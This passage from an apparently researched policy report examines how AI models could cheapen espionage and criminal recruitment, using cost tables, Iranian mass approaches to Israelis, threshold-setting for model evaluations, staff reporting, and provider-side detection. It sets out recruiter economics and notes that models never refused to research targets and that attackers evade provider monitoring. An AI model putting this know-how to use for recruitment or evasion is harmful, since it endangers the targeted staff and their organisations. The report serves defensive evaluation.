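Here C is the cost of a failed attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If 1 person in 100 is a viable target, G must be 99 times C for the attacker to break even.

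For a recruiter, C should include the damage from being reported. Suppose a recruit is worth $100,000, an approach costs $100 by hand or $1 with a model, and 5 per cent of failed approaches are reported. Suppose also that each report costs a criminal gang abroad $100 and an intelligence service $10,000.

| Recruiter | Cost of a failed approach | Share who must agree to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Gang, by hand | $105 | About 1 in 950 |
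| Gang, with a model | $6 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Intelligence service, by hand | $600 | About 1 in 170 |
| Intelligence service, with a model | $501 | About 1 in 200 |

In the campaign above, 1 person in 5,000 agreed. At that rate, the model turns the gang's losses into a profit but barely helps the intelligence service, because the service's main cost is exposure. To break even, the service would need a recruit to be worth about $2.5 million, compared with $3 million without the model. Lower costs could therefore matter a great deal for crime and much less for classic espionage, even with the same model and success rate.

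Approaching people in volume also requires many suitable targets. A gang that wants customer records can approach support staff at hundreds of companies. But an intelligence service that wants the plans for one weapon may have only 50 people to choose from, and at a success rate of 1 in 5,000 it could expect 0.01 recruits.

Former intelligence officers tend to stress trust and the handling of sources. Mulligan told Defense One (2026) that AI can help case officers persuade people, but that the work will keep an "essential human element" for the foreseeable future. SCSP, despite its enthusiasm for AI, warns that sources may stop cooperating if they discover they risked their lives for a machine. Just Security's *Intelligence Reimagined* describes some sources who accept or even demand contact without meetings, and others who badly need to see their case officer, who may be the only person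 they can talk to about their secret. A recruiter without human staff would therefore lose some sources but could keep others.

Exposure is the other limit. Mulligan expects AI to make surveillance cheaper and more effective, with cameras and facial recognition picking out possible meetings between officers and sources. If they are caught, at best the officer is expelled and the source goes to prison. Even a well-funded service can struggle under such conditions. A former official told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the CIA's recruitment of new agents had fallen by double-digit percentages since 2019. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, writes that Western services are quickly losing the ability to recruit safely in Russia and China.

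These problems mainly affect officers who have to work inside a police state. A recruiter who writes from abroad to people in an open society risks much less. Lisenbee's *Covert Connections* calls recruitment through LinkedIn a "low-risk, low-cost tactic". In June 2026 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 websites for fake consulting firms, which suspected Chinese agents had used to seek information from people with clearances. The recruiters used invented or stolen identities, AI-generated photographs and encrypted apps. Losing the websites probably did them little harm, although the publicity may have made future targets more careful.

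### Iran's mass approaches to Israelis

Iran's recruitment of Israelis is the best public example of what cheap recruitment approaches can achieve. The reporting doesn't show that Iran used AI to make these approaches, so any success came from volume, money and messaging apps. Israel Hayom's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Iranian Intelligence* (2025) reports that in December 2025 thousands of people received a text, apparently from Iran, that openly invited them to work for Iranian intelligence.

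Such a crude message can make sense. Herley argues that far-fetched scam emails save the scammer time, because only the most gullible people answer them. A text signed by Iranian intelligence similarly puts off most people who would later refuse. This helps the sender find receptive people, as a psychological profile would, but requires no information about the recipient.

The recruits were mostly of low value. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, reports at least 70 arrests and says that none of the suspects had access to classified information. Most earned no more than a few hundred dollars.

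But other cases do involve insiders. Prosecutors accuse one soldier of sending 27 pictures and videos of the Iron Dome air defence system to a handler for about $1,000 in cryptocurrency, according to All Israel News. Ynet's *Two Israeli Air Force technicians charged with spying for Iran* describes charges over information on fighter jets. In an earlier case, covered in JNS's *Two IDF reservists arrested for allegedly spying for Iran*, an Israeli police investigator said the Iranians "cast a net" and turned to military secrets once they learned they were dealing with soldiers. They found out who had access after people replied, so they didn't need to spot insiders in advance.

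Sources disagree about whether the recruits knew whom they were helping. New Lines says most were "clueless", while Israel Hayom says investigations and indictments show that the overwhelming majority knew. Suspects who claim ignorance and prosecutors who allege knowledge both have a motive to do so. This matters for testing because a model that can trick people into odd jobs may be unable to persuade them to commit treason.

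Iran's extra approaches don't seem to have brought in proportionately more recruits. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, recruitment attempts rose by 400 per cent in 2025. Israel Hayom puts the rise in arrests and investigations at more than 30 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, arrests and investigations per attempt fell by roughly three-quarters. This fits the view that willingness is the main limit on recruitment, but Shin Bet may also have caught a smaller share of recruits, or heard about more of the attempts after a public awareness campaign.

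Recruitment that takes little effort also attracts people who cheat the recruiter. The Jerusalem Post describes a man who falsely told his Iranian contact that he had served in military intelligence. Prosecutors say an accomplice used AI to forge two secret-looking documents for him, and that he received more than 76,000 shekels in all. He told investigators he was only trying to scam his contact. Mulligan warns that AI will make such fabrications easier to produce and harder to detect. A recruiter who uses AI to gain hundreds of sources may therefore need more human officers to check what they say.

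The scale argument would be stronger if there were cases of a small group using models to recruit people with valuable access and keep them cooperating for months, or if recruits increased in step with approaches. The case for bottlenecks would be stronger if approaches kept multiplying while the number of valuable recruits stayed flat, or if AI companies' records showed that people took over from models whenever a recruiter made a serious request. The scam operations described earlier already work that way, but cheaper and better models could change this.

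### Setting a threshold for concern

Developers could start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to a score. Suppose a regulator would be concerned if a model gave a criminal group one extra recruit per 1,000 approaches. In the example, the number of recruits per 1,000 approaches would have to rise from 0.2 to 1.2. A model that doubled both the replies and the share who stay in contact would reach only 0.8. To reach 1.2, it would also have to raise the share who agree from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

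A threshold based on success rates alone would ignore how many approaches an attacker can make, so testers should also estimate the cost per recruit. If 1 in 5,000 approaches produced a recruit, cutting the cost of each approach from $100 to $1 would cut the cost per recruit from $500,000 to $5,000, leaving out the cost of being reported.

Small trials can't show that a model is below such a threshold. If none of 100 volunteers agrees to the final request, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, three times the rate in the example. A common rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of people, so about 300 people would all have to refuse to show that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. A cautious developer would compare the top of the plausible range with the threshold, even though this will sometimes mean restricting a harmless model.

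The threshold also shouldn't require the precision that a vetting office needs, because a model too imprecise for vetting could still be useful for recruitment. In the earlier screening example, a vetting office would have to investigate all 10,000 false alarms, but a recruiter could message all of those people and ignore the ones who didn't answer.

That tolerance has limits, because mistakes hurt attackers too. Herley describes an attacker who can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. If attacking everyone in the most promising 1 per cent of the population would lose money, the attacker does best to pursue only the surest prospects, and reaches about 5 per cent of the viable targets. Anything that makes failed approaches do more harm to the attacker, such as more reports from staff, therefore protects people who would have said yes as well as those who would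 have said no.

### Reporting and training

Staff reports are valuable partly because they arrive early. If each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one report within the first 59 approaches (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). Doubling the reporting rate cuts the number of approaches to 29. After the first report, the employer could warn everyone else. A recruiter who used a model to contact all 1,000 people at once would reach them before any warning, but a warning could still arrive during the weeks of conversation that follow.

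Evidence on the effects of training comes mostly from phishing studies. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a year of continuous training with simulated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5 per cent in January to 2.8 per cent in August, before rising to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. At least 35.5 per cent of employees fell for an attack at some point. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks during onboarding periods, so training should probably start on the first day.

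Training can look more or less effective than it is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employers often train people because they have already clicked on something, so comparing trained with untrained staff mixes the effect of training with people's initial risk. It also treats reporting as an essential complement to avoiding clicks, because reports allow a quick response that protects everyone. DomainTools, citing Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, says training people to report phishing is helping, but click rates remain a concern.

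None of this measures how people respond to a friendly offer of consulting work. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches on professional networking sites, according to the UK government. The BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reports that many of the people approached are thought to have engaged at first. The government has released an app called Think Before You Link to help users check suspicious profiles.

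This report has no published figure for how many approaches the app has prevented. In a survey of 2,000 British professionals, more than half weren't confident about spotting fake profiles, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause of serious security breaches* (2025). The university concludes that relying on people to police themselves isn't working well. The survey shows that many people are unprepared, but not how they would have done without the official advice.

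People also need to feel safe when they report. Ynet's *Iran uses Telegram App to recruit Israelis, offers cash* cites Shin Bet as saying that many Israelis reported Iranian messages. But police also investigated soldiers who had failed to report the two reservists. JNS's *Iran’s new espionage playbook* describes a proposal for channels that let people report a contact without fear of prosecution. Such channels could matter most to someone who has already done a harmless-looking paid task and now wants to stop.

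### Reducing exposure and willingness

With their staff's consent, organisations could use a test of spotting and assessing to find out which public pages let a model identify people with sensitive access. They could then remove some of those pages and run the test again to measure the effect on the model's score, though this wouldn't measure the effect on real recruitment. Removing pages doesn't retrieve data that has already been stolen, and it wouldn't have stopped Yeo, whose targets sent him their résumés.

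A profile can also help protect the person it describes. Miyamoto and colleagues designed a system for Japanese universities that adds internal information, such as approval procedures and access rights, to each professor's vulnerability profile to create a "defence profile". Another model uses this defence profile to assess incoming emails and explain the risk. In a preliminary experiment, the system's advice fitted the professors' work, but the researchers haven't shown that the system prevents people from being deceived.

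AI models look promising for detecting ordinary phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97.25 per cent of 381 emails and raised no false alarms. A recruiter's first message is harder to classify because it may contain no dangerous link and look exactly like a real job offer. It may also arrive in a private LinkedIn account that the employer can't and shouldn't monitor.

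Helping staff who are in debt or distress would target the last step of the chain, where the person agrees to be recruited, whatever technology the recruiter uses. Halving the share who agree would halve the expected number of recruits, just as halving the share who reply would. The convicted spies in Project Slammer felt they lacked easier ways out of their situation, and a loan or confidential counselling might offer one. No study discussed here measures whether such help prevents espionage, and recruits are so rare that one employer could hardly detect the effect. But the help would benefit many people who were never going to betray anyone, provided that asking for it didn't put their jobs or clearances at risk.

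### What AI providers can detect

AI companies can see attempts that an employer can't, as OpenAI did with the two fake consultancies. Refusals are a weak defence at the research stage. The 2024 models that Heiding and colleagues used never refused to research the volunteers. AI companies may do better by looking for patterns across an account, such as one user writing to people with government access under several invented identities.

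Determined users will try to hide those patterns. Google reports that attackers now seek anonymous access to the best models through intermediaries and automated sign-ups. To estimate how much misuse a provider detects, testers could get its permission to run fictional recruitment campaigns through ordinary accounts, then count how many it catches.

Providers and police could also waste recruiters' time by filling their lists of prospects with decoy employees. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a similar system, in which language models posed as victims and started more than 2,600 exchanges with real scammers over five months. The paper presents this mainly as a way to collect intelligence, such as the bank accounts that scammers use. If 80 decoys joined the 20 real people who stayed in contact in the example, four in five of the recruiter's conversations would be wasted. That would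 hurt a recruiter with human staff far more than one whose conversations cost a few cents, although the decoys could still expose both kinds.

### The objection to profiling one's own staff

Employees may reasonably see a vulnerability test as spying on them. A list of who is in debt, getting divorced or angry with the boss would contain many false alarms, yet it could influence promotions. It would also help any recruiter who stole it, as the theft of the OPM files showed. Harsh security measures can also create the resentment they are meant to detect. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who found such treatment humiliating.

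This is a strong argument against letting employers search their staff's private lives for weaknesses. It is a weaker argument against checking what the organisation itself publishes, such as a staff directory that reveals who runs which system. An employer can fix that directory without looking into anyone's marriage or finances.

Staff who want a personal check could run it themselves or use an independent service, and only they would see the result. The employer would learn at most how many people took part and which kinds of company information revealed the most. It could not use the results to intervene with a particular person, but such profiles predict betrayal so poorly that keeping employees' trust matters more. Employees who trust their employer are also more likely to report a stranger's offer.
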